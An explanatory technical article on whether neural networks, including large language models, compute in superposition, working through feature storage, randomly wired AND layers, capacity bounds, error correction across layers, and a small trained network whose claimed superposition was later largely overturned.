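# Computation in Superposition in Large Language Models: The Indirect Evidence and What a Clear Case Would Require

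## What it means to compute in superposition

Computation in superposition is a proposed way for a layer of a neural network to compute more functions of its input than it has neurons. For example, a layer of 50 neurons might compute 100 separate non-linear functions, instead of the usual 50 or so, because each function draws on several neurons and each neuron contributes to several functions. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks from their weights and their activations (the numbers a network produces as it runs). Theorists have proved that computation in superposition is possible, and a few very small trained networks use it, but whether large language models do is an open question.

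### The parts of a language model

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back. Nearly all such models are transformers, in which attention layers carry information between positions and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately.

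An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the layer's input, adds a constant, and passes the total through a non-linear function. The simplest common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Large models mostly use smoother functions similar to ReLU, but much of the theory uses ReLU itself. The layer then adds a weighted combination of its neurons' outputs to the residual stream. Without the non-linear function, a hundred MLP layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

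Researchers describe what the activations encode in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction. When the property is present, a fixed pattern of numbers appears in the activations, scaled by the feature's value, and the patterns of different features are added together. Word vectors are a familiar example, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and don't firmly commit to any of them, which is a problem for any claim that depends on counting features.

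Most features seem to be sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that language models represent people with modest public profiles, including several of the paper's own authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one token in a million.

If every feature had its own neuron, one could interpret a network by labelling each neuron with its feature. Some neurons do respond to a single feature, but in language models they appear to be rare. They are more common in image models, but even there some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It detects whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than something subtle that cats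 and cars share.

### Storing three features in two dimensions

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is that networks store more features than they have dimensions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, yet it can hold three features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case. Place the three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

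- feature 1 at (1, 0)
- feature 2 at (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 at (−0.5, −0.87)

We recover a feature by taking a weighted sum of the two stored numbers, called a readout, with the feature's own direction as the weights. If only feature 1 is active, with value 0.8, the stored point is (0.8, 0) and the three readouts are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. The first is correct, but the other two should be zero. These errors are called interference, and they arise because the directions overlap. Features in this example are never negative, so applying a ReLU to each readout sets the −0.4s to zero and recovers all three features exactly.

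The scheme fails when features are active at the same time. With features 1 and 2 both at 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both active features are read at half their true value. With all three at 1, the stored point is (0, 0), which is also the point for no active features, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Sparsity matters because if features rarely coincide, these errors are rare too, and the network may gain more from the extra feature than it loses. This tradeoff improves in larger spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

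A model represents features in superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a model does this. If two features each sit on their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. But the directions are still perpendicular and, as Shi and colleagues point out, there are still no more features than dimensions.

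### Working out an answer

Everything so far concerns storage. Now let *a* be 1 if the first of two words is "social" and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be 1 if the second is "security" and 0 otherwise. An attention layer can bring both values to the same position. Detecting when both are 1 is useful because the phrase means something that neither word means alone. The AND function is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and a single neuron can compute it as ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1).

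| *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* − 1 | ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) | Best weighted sum, (*a* + *b*)/2 − 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The last column shows how close one can get to AND without the non-linear step. For any weighted sum plus a constant, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For AND, the two sums are 1 and 0. The errors at the four points must together account for this difference of 1, so at least one error must be 1/4 or more in size.

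A threshold at one half would still give the right answer despite an error of a quarter, but the threshold is itself a non-linear step, and the information about pairing is missing until it is applied. Suppose a later layer has to compute how many of two phrases are present, (*a* AND *b*) + (*c* AND *d*). Adding the two weighted sums gives (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* − 1)/2. This is 0.5 both when *a* and *b* are active, where the right answer is 1, and when *a* and *c* are active, where the right answer is 0. A network can therefore store both words of a phrase perfectly without yet having computed that they form the phrase.

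A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, so a layer that used one neuron to compute the AND of each pair would need 4,950 neurons, each with a clear meaning. A layer computes in superposition when it computes more functions than it has neurons, by spreading each function over several neurons and using each neuron for several functions. This adds a second source of interference, because a neuron that contributes to the readout for "social security" may also fire on an unrelated phrase, and the other neurons in that readout have to outweigh it.

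The claim that a network computes in superposition is stronger than the claim that it stores features that way, and neither the evidence nor the arithmetic for storage carries over. A network might compute each AND in a dedicated neuron and then pack the answers into overlapping directions. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, call this kind of superposition representational, because it helps to pass information through a bottleneck but plays no part in the computation. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, also observe that earlier research had concentrated on how networks encode features, and they proved that computing with features takes a larger network than encoding them. According to Shi and colleagues, the width needed to store sparse yes-or-no features grows only with the logarithm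 of their number. But a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any requested list of pairwise ANDs needs a width that grows at least as fast as the square root of the list's length. Ignoring constants, a million outputs would need a width of about 20 to store and at least 1,000 to compute.

### Four claims of rising strength

The statement that a model "computes the AND of *social* and *security* in superposition" combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

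1. *Readable.* Some readout of the layer's activations gives the value of the function. The standard of accuracy matters a great deal here. The plain sum *a* + *b* is already higher when both words are present, so a test that asks only for a dividing line between the two cases will find the AND in the layer's input, before anything has computed it. Hänni and colleagues therefore require the readout to come within a small fixed error of 0 or 1 on every input.
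2. *Computed.* The layer itself produces the function. An accurate value was not available in its input, and the non-linear step of its neurons creates one. This excludes the case where an earlier layer did the work and this one merely hands the answer on.
3. *Shared.* Several neurons produce the function jointly, the same neurons also serve other functions, and the layer computes more such functions than it has neurons. The last part calls for a count, and a single well-studied example cannot supply it.
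4. *Used.* Later layers depend on the result, so that changing it changes what the model goes on to do in the way the function predicts.

A theorem shows why the fourth claim is needed. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights very probably allows an accurate readout of the AND of every pair of its inputs, provided that few inputs are active at once. The layer's own non-linear step produces these ANDs, which are spread across its neurons and can far outnumber the neurons. The random layer therefore passes the first three tests in a weak sense, even though nothing depends on any of the ANDs.

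A network can also use a function without sharing neurons between functions. If one dedicated neuron detects "social security" and later layers rely on it, the network computes and uses the function, but not in superposition. The full claim requires all four parts to hold for the same functions. Shi and colleagues propose a finer scale of six levels, from a feature's statistical presence in the activations up to an account that predicts the effects of interventions it was not fitted to. Sharing has to be established separately because it is a property of a whole layer, while the scale grades what is known about a feature.

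### Where the idea came from

Olah and colleagues introduced the term "superposition" to the study of network circuits to describe what happens to a car feature in InceptionV1. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The connections to the next layer spread the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, although Olah and colleagues had expected another clean car neuron there. They suggested that this saves neurons, since a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together. By the distinctions above, this is a case of storage, because one neuron had already detected the car before the mixing occurred.

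Elhage and colleagues studied computation in superposition by training a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Computing an absolute value normally takes two neurons, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so the network's 100 inputs would normally require 200 neurons, but it had only 40. When many inputs were non-zero at once, each neuron learned to handle a single feature, but when inputs were sparse enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons, and many neurons became polysemantic.

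*Toy Models of Superposition* traces the mechanism in a network with only a little sharing of neurons. The network concentrates most of the interference in one answer and then suppresses it there. In the paper's illustration, a neuron weights input 1 by 2 and input 2 by −1/2, then passes its output to answer 1 with a weight of 1/2 and to answer 2 with a weight of 2. If input 2 alone is −1, the neuron outputs 1/2, so answer 2 correctly receives 1 and answer 1 receives a spurious 1/4. If input 1 alone is 1, the neuron outputs 2, so answer 1 correctly receives 1 but answer 2 receives a spurious 4. Another neuron strongly lowers answer 2 in exactly that situation, and a final ReLU turns the negative total into zero.

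This was a real but limited demonstration. Elhage and colleagues could not measure how much extra computation the sharing allowed, because making the inputs sparser also changes the task, and errors on different tasks are not comparable. The task also doesn't require the network to combine features, since absolute value takes one input at a time.

In 2024, Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni, joined by Lawrence Chan for the formal paper, developed a general theory whose central task is computing the AND of every pair of features. Hänni and colleagues judged that previous models either involved almost no computation or did part of it outside superposition. They proved that one layer can compute all the pairwise ANDs with far fewer neurons than pairs, and argued that such layers can be chained if other layers between them clean up the accumulated interference.

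### What hangs on the answer, and where the evidence stands

Interpreting a network neuron by neuron works only if individual neurons are meaningful units. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that cannot be examined separately. If the network used superposition only for storage, dedicated neurons would still do the computing and could be found. With computation in superposition, no single neuron performs a given function, and removing a neuron would slightly weaken many functions instead of disabling one.

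*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), describes a polysemantic network as a compressed version of a larger hypothetical network in which every neuron has one meaning. On this view, the task is to recover the larger network, which is roughly what sparse autoencoders and transcoders, two kinds of added network, attempt. For safety, Elhage and colleagues would like to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive, and they think a promising route is to list all its features and show which circuits they do not take part in. A list of neurons would not work for this if several features share each neuron.

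In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (June 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim wrote that the case for any superposition in language models was indirect and that the case for computation in superposition was only theoretical. They then ran a first empirical test on six models. Small disturbances to the residual stream tended to die out in later layers, but less so along candidate feature directions than along mixtures of them. The theory predicts this pattern, but the test does not identify any specific function or the neurons that compute it.

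The evidence from small networks is firmer. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, July 2026) describes a trained network in which 50 neurons compute an approximate ReLU of each of 100 inputs, and explains most of how it does so. The paper also states that, until very recently, no small model had learned to compute in superposition through training rather than being designed by hand to do it. This leaves out the absolute-value network of 2022, perhaps because the part of it that anyone traced involved so little sharing of neurons. No published study appears to have traced such a circuit in a language model from the features that enter a layer, through the neurons that share the computation, to the later layers that use the result.

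## How one layer can compute more functions than it has neurons, and what traces this leaves

Hänni and colleagues approximately compute the AND of every pair of features with a layer of random connections. Working through their construction by hand shows why it needs fewer than one neuron per pair and what drawbacks this has.

### A randomly wired layer

The construction has three steps.

1. Connect each feature to each neuron with a fixed probability. A connection has weight 1, and all other weights are 0.
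2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron then outputs ReLU(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of active features that reach it.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of the neurons that both features reach.

A feature's codeword is the set of neurons it connects to. With 100 features, 1,000 neurons and a connection probability of 0.1, each codeword has about 100 neurons, and any two codewords share about 10. Those shared neurons act as the detector for that pair of features. Each neuron receives input from about 10 features, so it belongs to the detectors of about 50 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

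If "social" is the only active feature, every neuron in its codeword receives 1 and outputs 0, so the readout for "social security" is exactly 0. If both words are present, the 10 shared neurons receive 2 and output 1, and the readout is 1. Each of these neurons would also fire for dozens of other pairs, so it takes all 10 firing at once to identify the phrase.

Errors appear when something else is active. Suppose "social" is present without "security", but the text is in French and the model has a feature for that. A detector neuron for "social security" fires wrongly if the French feature also reaches it, which happens for about one neuron in ten. The readout is therefore about 0.1 when it should be 0. More active features make this worse, as the average readouts for a single pair show:

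| Active features in total | Both members of the pair active | Only one active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.41 |

With 11 active features, a phrase with only one of its words present gives the same readout as a complete phrase with no other features active. The gap between "both" and "only one" stays at 0.9 in every row, so a decoder given the number of active features could correct for the drift. But a later neuron with a fixed threshold of one half would start to fail at about six active features.

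These are averages, and some pairs do worse. With one member of a pair and one unrelated feature active, the readout reaches a half or more in roughly one combination out of 240. This happens when the pair shares few neurons or when the unrelated feature reaches many of those neurons. Guaranteeing a correct readout for every pair on every input therefore takes more neurons per pair than the averages suggest.

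### Why the saving grows with the number of features

The number of features doesn't affect the averages in the table. If 10,000 features are connected to the same 1,000 neurons with the same probability, there are about 50 million pairs, each still with about 10 neurons and the same average readouts. With more pairs, the chance that at least one has a bad readout goes up, but a modest increase in the neurons per pair makes up for that. Improving accuracy takes a larger increase, because halving the false signal means halving the connection probability, and keeping 10 neurons per pair then takes four times as many neurons in total.

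The first theorem of Hänni and colleagues rests on this reasoning. For a fixed number of active features, a layer can compute all pairwise ANDs of *m* features to within an error ε using a number of neurons that grows as a power of log *m*, divided by ε². Their proof sketch uses the eighth power, which, as Shi and colleagues point out, is about 25 billion for a million features. At an error of 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as one neuron per pair. The theorem describes what happens as *m* grows without limit, and it's a poor guide to what a layer of realistic size can do. The small example above is a better guide, although it lacks the theorem's guarantee.

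No choice of readouts can remove the errors altogether, because weighted sums of 1,000 neuron outputs and a constant give at most 1,001 linearly independent functions, and the 4,950 ANDs are all linearly independent. By a standard inequality on matrix rank, whatever the weights, at least one of the 4,950 readouts must be wrong by about 0.027 or more on some input with only two active features. Computation in superposition therefore works only if later parts of the network can tolerate small errors or remove them.

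The method also works for more than two features. With a bias of −2, a neuron fires when three of its features are active. More negative biases handle larger groups, which need denser connections. Sums of ANDs give other logical functions. For example, "exactly one of *a* and *b*" equals *a* + *b* − 2(*a* AND *b*).

### Inputs that already overlap

In the example, each feature has its own input. A transformer's MLP layer instead reads the residual stream, where features may already overlap. If they do, each neuron must recover its features from the stream before adding them up, and every recovered value carries some interference.

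A rough calculation shows how many features a layer can handle. If the stream has *d* dimensions and the *m* features have random directions, the typical interference on one recovered feature is about 1/√*d*. A neuron that adds up *k* features also adds up their errors, which have random signs and so total about √(*k*/*d*). This total stays small only if *k* is well below *d*. In a layer of *d* neurons, the connection probability has to be about 1/√*d* for every pair of features to share a few neurons, so *k* is about *m*/√*d*. Therefore *m* can be at most about *d*^(3/2), and the layer needs about *m*^(2/3) neurons. Ignoring logarithms, 10,000 neurons would be enough for a million features.

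Hänni and colleagues' main result is that Õ(*m*^(2/3)) neurons are enough for all pairs of *m* features, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. (Õ leaves out constants and powers of the logarithm.) The result assumes yes-or-no features, a fixed limit on how many are active, and a fixed tolerance for error. Their formal theorem for overlapping inputs gives a smaller figure, Õ(√*m*/ε²). Counting the noise doesn't show that the 0-and-1 wiring can reach this figure, so *m*^(2/3) seems the safer one to quote for this construction.

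### How small the layer can be

Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* uses a counting argument to derive its lower bound for a network that can be set to compute any chosen list of *m*′ ANDs. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to distinguish all the possible lists. For instance, the 4,950 pairs among 100 features yield about 2^12,100 ordered lists of 1,000 ANDs. The weights therefore need at least 12,100 bits, or about 12 per AND.

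Computing *m*′ functions generally takes on the order of *m*′ log *m*′ bits in the weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs on the order of *m*′ log *m*′ parameters. If the weights also form a fixed number of square matrices, it needs on the order of √(*m*′ log *m*′) neurons. So *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* functions in superposition.

The bounds hold for any activation function, even if the network is wrong on a fixed share of inputs below one half. They are weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. They also don't apply to any particular list of functions, which might have some regularity that lets a smaller network compute it.

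The randomly wired layer does not break the limit, even though its width hardly grows while the number of pairs grows with the square of *m*. The layer always computes every pair, so its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The readouts specify that instead. Each of the 4,950 pairs has its own list of neurons to average, and any later layer that uses a particular pair has to store that list in its own weights. Adler and Shavit's limit applies to the whole computation, including packing the chosen outputs back into a narrow layer where the next one can use them.

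*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* also constructs a network that comes close to the limit. In the paper's final version, this network needs on the order of √*m*′ log *m*′ neurons, which exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of the square root of a logarithm. The proof covers inputs with at most two active features. Allowing *v* active features multiplies the width by about *v*2^*v* and a further logarithm, so allowing ten would make the network more than 10,000 times wider.

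The design gives the phrase "social security" a codeword and connects both words to every neuron in it, whereas random wiring gives "social" and "security" a codeword each and relies on chance overlap. Adler and Shavit call this an output channel, and small trained networks learn it too. It works well for a word that appears in few phrases. A word that appears in many would reach too many neurons, so for such words the design goes back to one codeword per input. The threshold is the fourth root of the number of outputs, or about 32 phrases per word in a network with a million outputs.

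### Why a sequence of layers needs error correction

A single layer can leave small errors in its outputs, and these errors grow as later layers of a deep network compute with them. Suppose *a* and *b* should both be 1 but arrive as 1.01. The neuron ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) outputs 1.02, so the error has doubled. After five such layers the error is 0.32, and after six it is 0.64, which is too large to reliably tell a 0 from a 1.

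The ReLU removes some errors. If *a* and *b* should both be 0 but are each 0.1, the neuron receives −0.8 and outputs exactly 0. Errors can get through when one input is active, because the neuron is then at its threshold. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, it outputs 0.1, so the error passes through unchanged. The false signals in the randomly wired layer are also all positive, so they add up, whereas signals with random signs would partly cancel.

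Computing with features over several layers also requires more than a dividing line between the inputs that have a feature and those that don't. Hänni and colleagues give an example of two features that each have such a line, but whose AND no MLP layer of any width can make separable, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the lines. Further layers can use feature values that stay within a small distance of 0 or 1, but being on the correct side of a line may not be enough for even one more layer.

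The remedy is to push values back towards 0 and 1 before using them again. Two ReLUs are enough for one value:

3·ReLU(*x* − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(*x* − 2/3)

This is 0 for any *x* below 1/3 and 1 for any *x* above 2/3, so 0.1 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1. But cleaning every feature like this takes two neurons per feature, which gives up the benefit of superposition.

Hänni and colleagues avoid that overhead by removing errors from each neuron's input instead of from each feature. Their correction layer gives each feature a new random codeword with weights of +1 and −1. Without errors, every neuron in the layer would receive a whole number, usually −1, 0 or 1. Small errors from many features shift this input, so a staircase function made of a few ReLUs rounds it to the nearest whole number. The rounding removes the errors completely if they total less than 1/3 at that neuron. Averaging over a feature's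 codeword, with the signs taken into account, then recovers the feature. The new codewords overlap, which causes some interference, but it is low and doesn't add to the earlier interference.

A network can imitate a long logical circuit by alternating AND layers with correction layers. For a circuit with *m* gates in each layer and at most *s* active at any stage, the stated width is Õ(*m*^(2/3)*s*²), and the network needs twice as many layers as the circuit. It may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so the exact exponent deserves some caution. Adler and Shavit's design removes the noise at each stage by thresholding and gets exact answers.

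Both kinds of correction rely on the features being yes-or-no. Rounding works because 0.9 can only be a 1 with some error. If 0.9 were also a legitimate value, no layer could distinguish it from a 1 with some error, and a network could at most suppress small signals that should be zero.

### From AND gates to whole networks

Much of what a language model does probably takes more than single logic gates. In 2024 Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel of Apollo Research extended the idea from AND gates to arbitrary small networks. They considered *T* small networks that do unrelated tasks, with only *k* of them active on a given input, and asked how many would fit into one large network.

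The construction gives each small network a random subspace of the large network's residual stream and copies each small network's neurons onto several neurons in the large one. This causes two kinds of interference. The subspaces overlap, so an inactive small network receives faint input from the active ones. The small networks also share neurons, so some neurons give wrong values when two networks that share them are active at once. Averaging over the copies corrects for the wrong values, and the faint inputs are the main constraint.

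Suppose each small network has *m* neurons per layer and a residual stream of width *d*, and the large one has *M* neurons per layer and width *D*. Apollo Research estimated that, with *k* small networks active at a time, about *MD*/(*kmd*) would fit, ignoring logarithms. For example, if the small networks have 10 neurons and 10 dimensions and the large one has 10,000 of each, dedicated neurons would allow 1,000 small networks. With 10 active at a time, the formula gives 100,000. Capacity therefore depends on the number of weights rather than the number of neurons, which agrees with the bit-counting argument for ANDs.

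The estimate was right for one layer but wrong for several, and since August 2025 the Apollo Research post has included a correction and a link to a repaired version. The estimate fails over several layers because the small networks that are idle on the current input still have their weights in the large one. Each idle network picks up a little noise, processes it and writes the result back, and with tens of thousands of them the total is large. Unless something stops it, the noise grows in each layer by a factor of about √(*Td*/*D*), where *d* and *D* now stand for the numbers of neurons per layer. This factor is greater than 1 whenever the small networks have more neurons in total than the large one, which is the situation superposition is meant to make possible. In the example, the factor is 10 per layer.

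The repair requires the neurons of an inactive network to sit far enough below their thresholds that the ReLU still outputs exactly zero when there is a little noise. Noise can then spread only through the small fraction of neurons that active networks keep above threshold. The repair also places the copies so that two small neurons never share more than one large neuron, and reshuffles the placement at every layer so that the same networks don't keep interfering with each other. The typical error in an active network now grows with the square root of the number of layers, rather than exponentially.

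If every small network must work on every input, the capacity falls to about *D*²/(*kd*)², ignoring logarithms. That is 10,000 small networks in the example, still ten times what dedicated neurons allow. But the safety margin is fragile. Once the noise is strong enough to activate some idle neurons, they let in more noise, which activates others. A hand-coded version had 1,000 neurons and 557 circuits of four neurons each, where dedicated neurons would have allowed 250 circuits. Most of the 557 gave useful answers for two or three layers before the noise became too strong.

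These results concern what a network could compute with suitable weights, which gradient descent may never find. Apollo Research also note that the copies of a small network's neuron can be spread over several layers of the large network. If a trained model does this, a search that looks at each layer separately might find only fragments of the computation.

### Traces to look for in a trained model

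No one expects a trained model to contain weights of exactly 0 and 1, so a search has to rely on looser signs.

- *Overlapping codewords.* Theory requires these, since shared neurons are part of what computation in superposition means. Theory does not settle how large the codewords are. Hänni and colleagues expect a network that relies heavily on superposition to spread most features over more than a few neurons. Noise in deep networks sets a limit in the other direction, since every neuron that a circuit holds open also lets noise in. The amount of overlap may reveal the design. In the worked example, two words share about 10 neurons by chance, so finding 40 would suggest a codeword built for the phrase.

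- *Large input weights with negative biases.* These belong to particular constructions. In the AND layer, one active feature brings a neuron to its threshold and a second pushes it over. But the untrained random layers that also make every pairwise AND readable need no bias at all. A dedicated neuron that computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) has the same large weights and negative bias too, so this sign cannot distinguish shared neurons from dedicated ones.

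- *Functions that rarely occur together.* All the constructions need few features or circuits to be active at once. They don't need the particular functions that share a neuron to avoid each other, because most of them assign neurons at random. A trained network could do better than random by sharing neurons mainly between functions that seldom coincide. A link between sharing and rare coincidence would therefore count as evidence, whereas rarity alone is just as compatible with dedicated neurons.

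- *Predictable false signals.* Theory requires some error whenever a layer has more independent functions to read out than neurons. The wiring determines where the errors fall, which makes this the most specific of the five signs. Someone who has identified the detector neurons for "social security" can work out from the weights which unrelated features reach them, predict the false readout for each, and check. Dedicated neurons would not produce this pattern. The check has to use the layer's own output, because later layers may remove the errors. In the AND layer every false signal is positive, but that is a quirk of its 0-and-1 weights.

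- *Error correction.* A single layer doesn't need it, but the known constructions for many layers fail without it. Its form varies between them, from rounding to a threshold that keeps idle circuits silent. What they have in common is that small disturbances die out while real features get through. A model that only stored its features in superposition would benefit from the same cleaning, so error correction is a sign of superposition in general and not specifically of computation.

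## What small trained networks do, and how one claim was overturned

Researchers choose the functions a small trained network has to compute, so they can use it to check whether a supposed sign of computation in superposition appears only when it should. Small networks also show which solutions training finds, and these may differ from the ones theorists design. For instance, the forum post *Computation in Superposition* describes a six-neuron network that learned to recognise famous names partly with shared neurons and partly with cancelling scores, which need no superposition.

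The most instructive case is a network that seemed to compute in superposition but probably didn't. Three papers describe it, and Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three.

### One hundred functions, fifty neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tested a method that splits a network's weights into components. They trained a network with a single layer of 50 ReLU neurons to output *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 inputs *x*. Each input was usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix gave each input its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and the transpose of that matrix read the outputs back. The stream carried the *x* term past the neurons, so the neurons seemed to have only the 100 ReLUs left to compute.

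With too few neurons, the simplest strategy is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the other 50. The average of ReLU(*x*)² for *x* between −1 and 1 is 1/6, so ignoring half of the inputs gives an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network's error was about 0.06.

The network's weights also looked consistent with computation in superposition. Several neurons contributed to each input, each neuron contributed to several inputs, and no group of inputs was favoured. The decomposition method found components that each handled one input. Removing half of the components barely changed the output as long as the relevant one stayed in, but removing the relevant one greatly increased the error.

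Braun and colleagues still doubted that the solution was computation in superposition because it seemed to depend too little on sparsity, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

### A linear term hidden in the task

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) showed in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the neurons also served a second function. Their argument has four steps, in which *E* is the matrix that places the inputs in the residual stream.

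1. The stream starts as *Ex*, and the neurons add their output to it.
2. The readout multiplies the stream by the transpose of *E*. The network's output is therefore *E*ᵀ*Ex* plus whatever the neurons contribute.
3. The output should be *x* + ReLU(*x*). Subtracting the part that bypasses the neurons leaves them with ReLU(*x*) + *x* − *E*ᵀ*Ex*.
4. Write *M* for *I* − *E*ᵀ*E*, where *I* is the identity matrix. The neurons' target is then *y* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*.

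If the 100 directions were perpendicular, *M* would be zero. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so each input leaks about 3% of its value into every other output, with a random sign. The neurons have to undo these leaks as well as compute the ReLUs.

The mixing term makes a low loss easier to reach, even though it gives the network more to compute. Suppose two inputs share one neuron, and each input is tested alone at 1 and at −1. Without mixing, the lowest possible total squared error is 1, which the neuron reaches by handling one input and ignoring the other. If the mixing term adds 0.3 of each input to the other's target, a neuron that computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and sends 0.65 of the result to each output has a total error of 0.67. The same neuron has an error of 1.09 without mixing, which is worse than ignoring an input.

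Mixing helps because it makes some combinations of inputs matter more than others, so the 50 neurons can cover the 50 combinations that account for most of the target. Without mixing, all 100 directions are equally important, and the neurons can cover only half of them.

The experiments fit this explanation. When Bhagat and colleagues set *M* to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. As they increased the size of its entries, the loss fell almost linearly until a typical entry reached about 0.03, then rose. Random matrices unrelated to any embedding gave a similar advantage. The trained neurons' weights also lay mostly in the 50 directions that *M* strengthens most.

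The original embedding gives *M* almost exactly the size that helps most. An earlier forum version of the rebuttal, *Compressed Computation is probably not Computation in Superposition* (2025), calls this match a coincidence. But Braun and colleagues chose 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the simple baseline at that width, and choosing a setting because it shows the expected effect can easily select for an artefact.

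One remaining defence was that mixing had only helped training to find a solution that really did compute 100 ReLUs. To check this, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. The loss immediately returned to the baseline level.

The rebuttal has gaps. Shi and colleagues note that its curves come from single runs without error bars. Weights built directly from *M* also beat the baseline but did not match the trained network, so the mechanism is only partly understood. But the central result has held up. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained ten networks with no mixing under the usual squared error, and all ten learned half of the features and ignored the rest.

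### Changing the loss

A commenter on the forum version suggested that such a network might do better with a loss that punishes large errors more heavily than squared error does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this. They removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly the ReLU of each input, and trained on the average fourth power of the error. The network then handled all 100 features about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 had the same effect.

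A short calculation shows why the exponent matters. It sets each of the 100 inputs to 1 in turn and keeps the others at zero. If a network has more outputs than neurons and handles every input, each input must leak into the other outputs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) derives a standard bound for this kind of readout, under which the typical leak is at least a tenth of the correct signal. The table compares dedicated neurons with shared neurons that just meet the bound.

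| Solution | Output that should be 1 | Outputs that should be 0 | Total squared error | Total fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dedicated neurons | 1 for half of the inputs, 0 for the rest | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Shared neurons, low scale | 0.5 | about ±0.05 | 50 | 6.3 |
| Shared neurons, higher scale | 0.82 | about ±0.08 | 71 | 0.56 |

Under squared error, sharing neurons can at best match using dedicated ones. When several inputs are active at once, dedicated neurons can do better, because a positive and a negative input partly cancel in a neuron that they share. Under the fourth power, sharing does much better, because an error of one half counts only a sixteenth as much as an error of 1, and the many small leaks add almost nothing to the total.

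The third row uses the scale that minimises the fourth-power error, which makes the correct output 0.82 instead of 1. The trained network's outputs are also systematically too small, at about 0.81 of the true ReLU, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain as a way to limit leakage into the inactive outputs. The close agreement is partly luck, since the calculation ignores inputs that are active together. The calculation also overstates the benefit of sharing neurons, giving dedicated neurons about 90 times the loss of shared ones in the table, compared with about 28 times in the experiment.

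### The code that the network learned

Each feature has a large positive input weight, about 0.34, on 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, which form its codeword, and a slightly negative weight, about −0.02, on the others. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so two codewords share about half a neuron on average. A positive input switches on the feature's codeword and a negative input leaves it off, which is how the layer computes the ReLU.

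Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description in three ways.

The first test moved the activations that one feature produces on its codeword to the codeword of a second feature. If the network identifies a feature by which neurons fire, its largest output should then be for the second feature. This happened for every pair of features with codewords of equal length.

The second test looked at the readout, whose weights are almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights (the matrix that comes closest to undoing them). Because the codewords overlap little, the readout mostly reads each feature from its own codeword, with small corrections for the overlaps. Replacing the trained readout with the pseudoinverse raised the loss by 15%. A new network trained with the pseudoinverse built in had a loss only 5% higher than the original network's.

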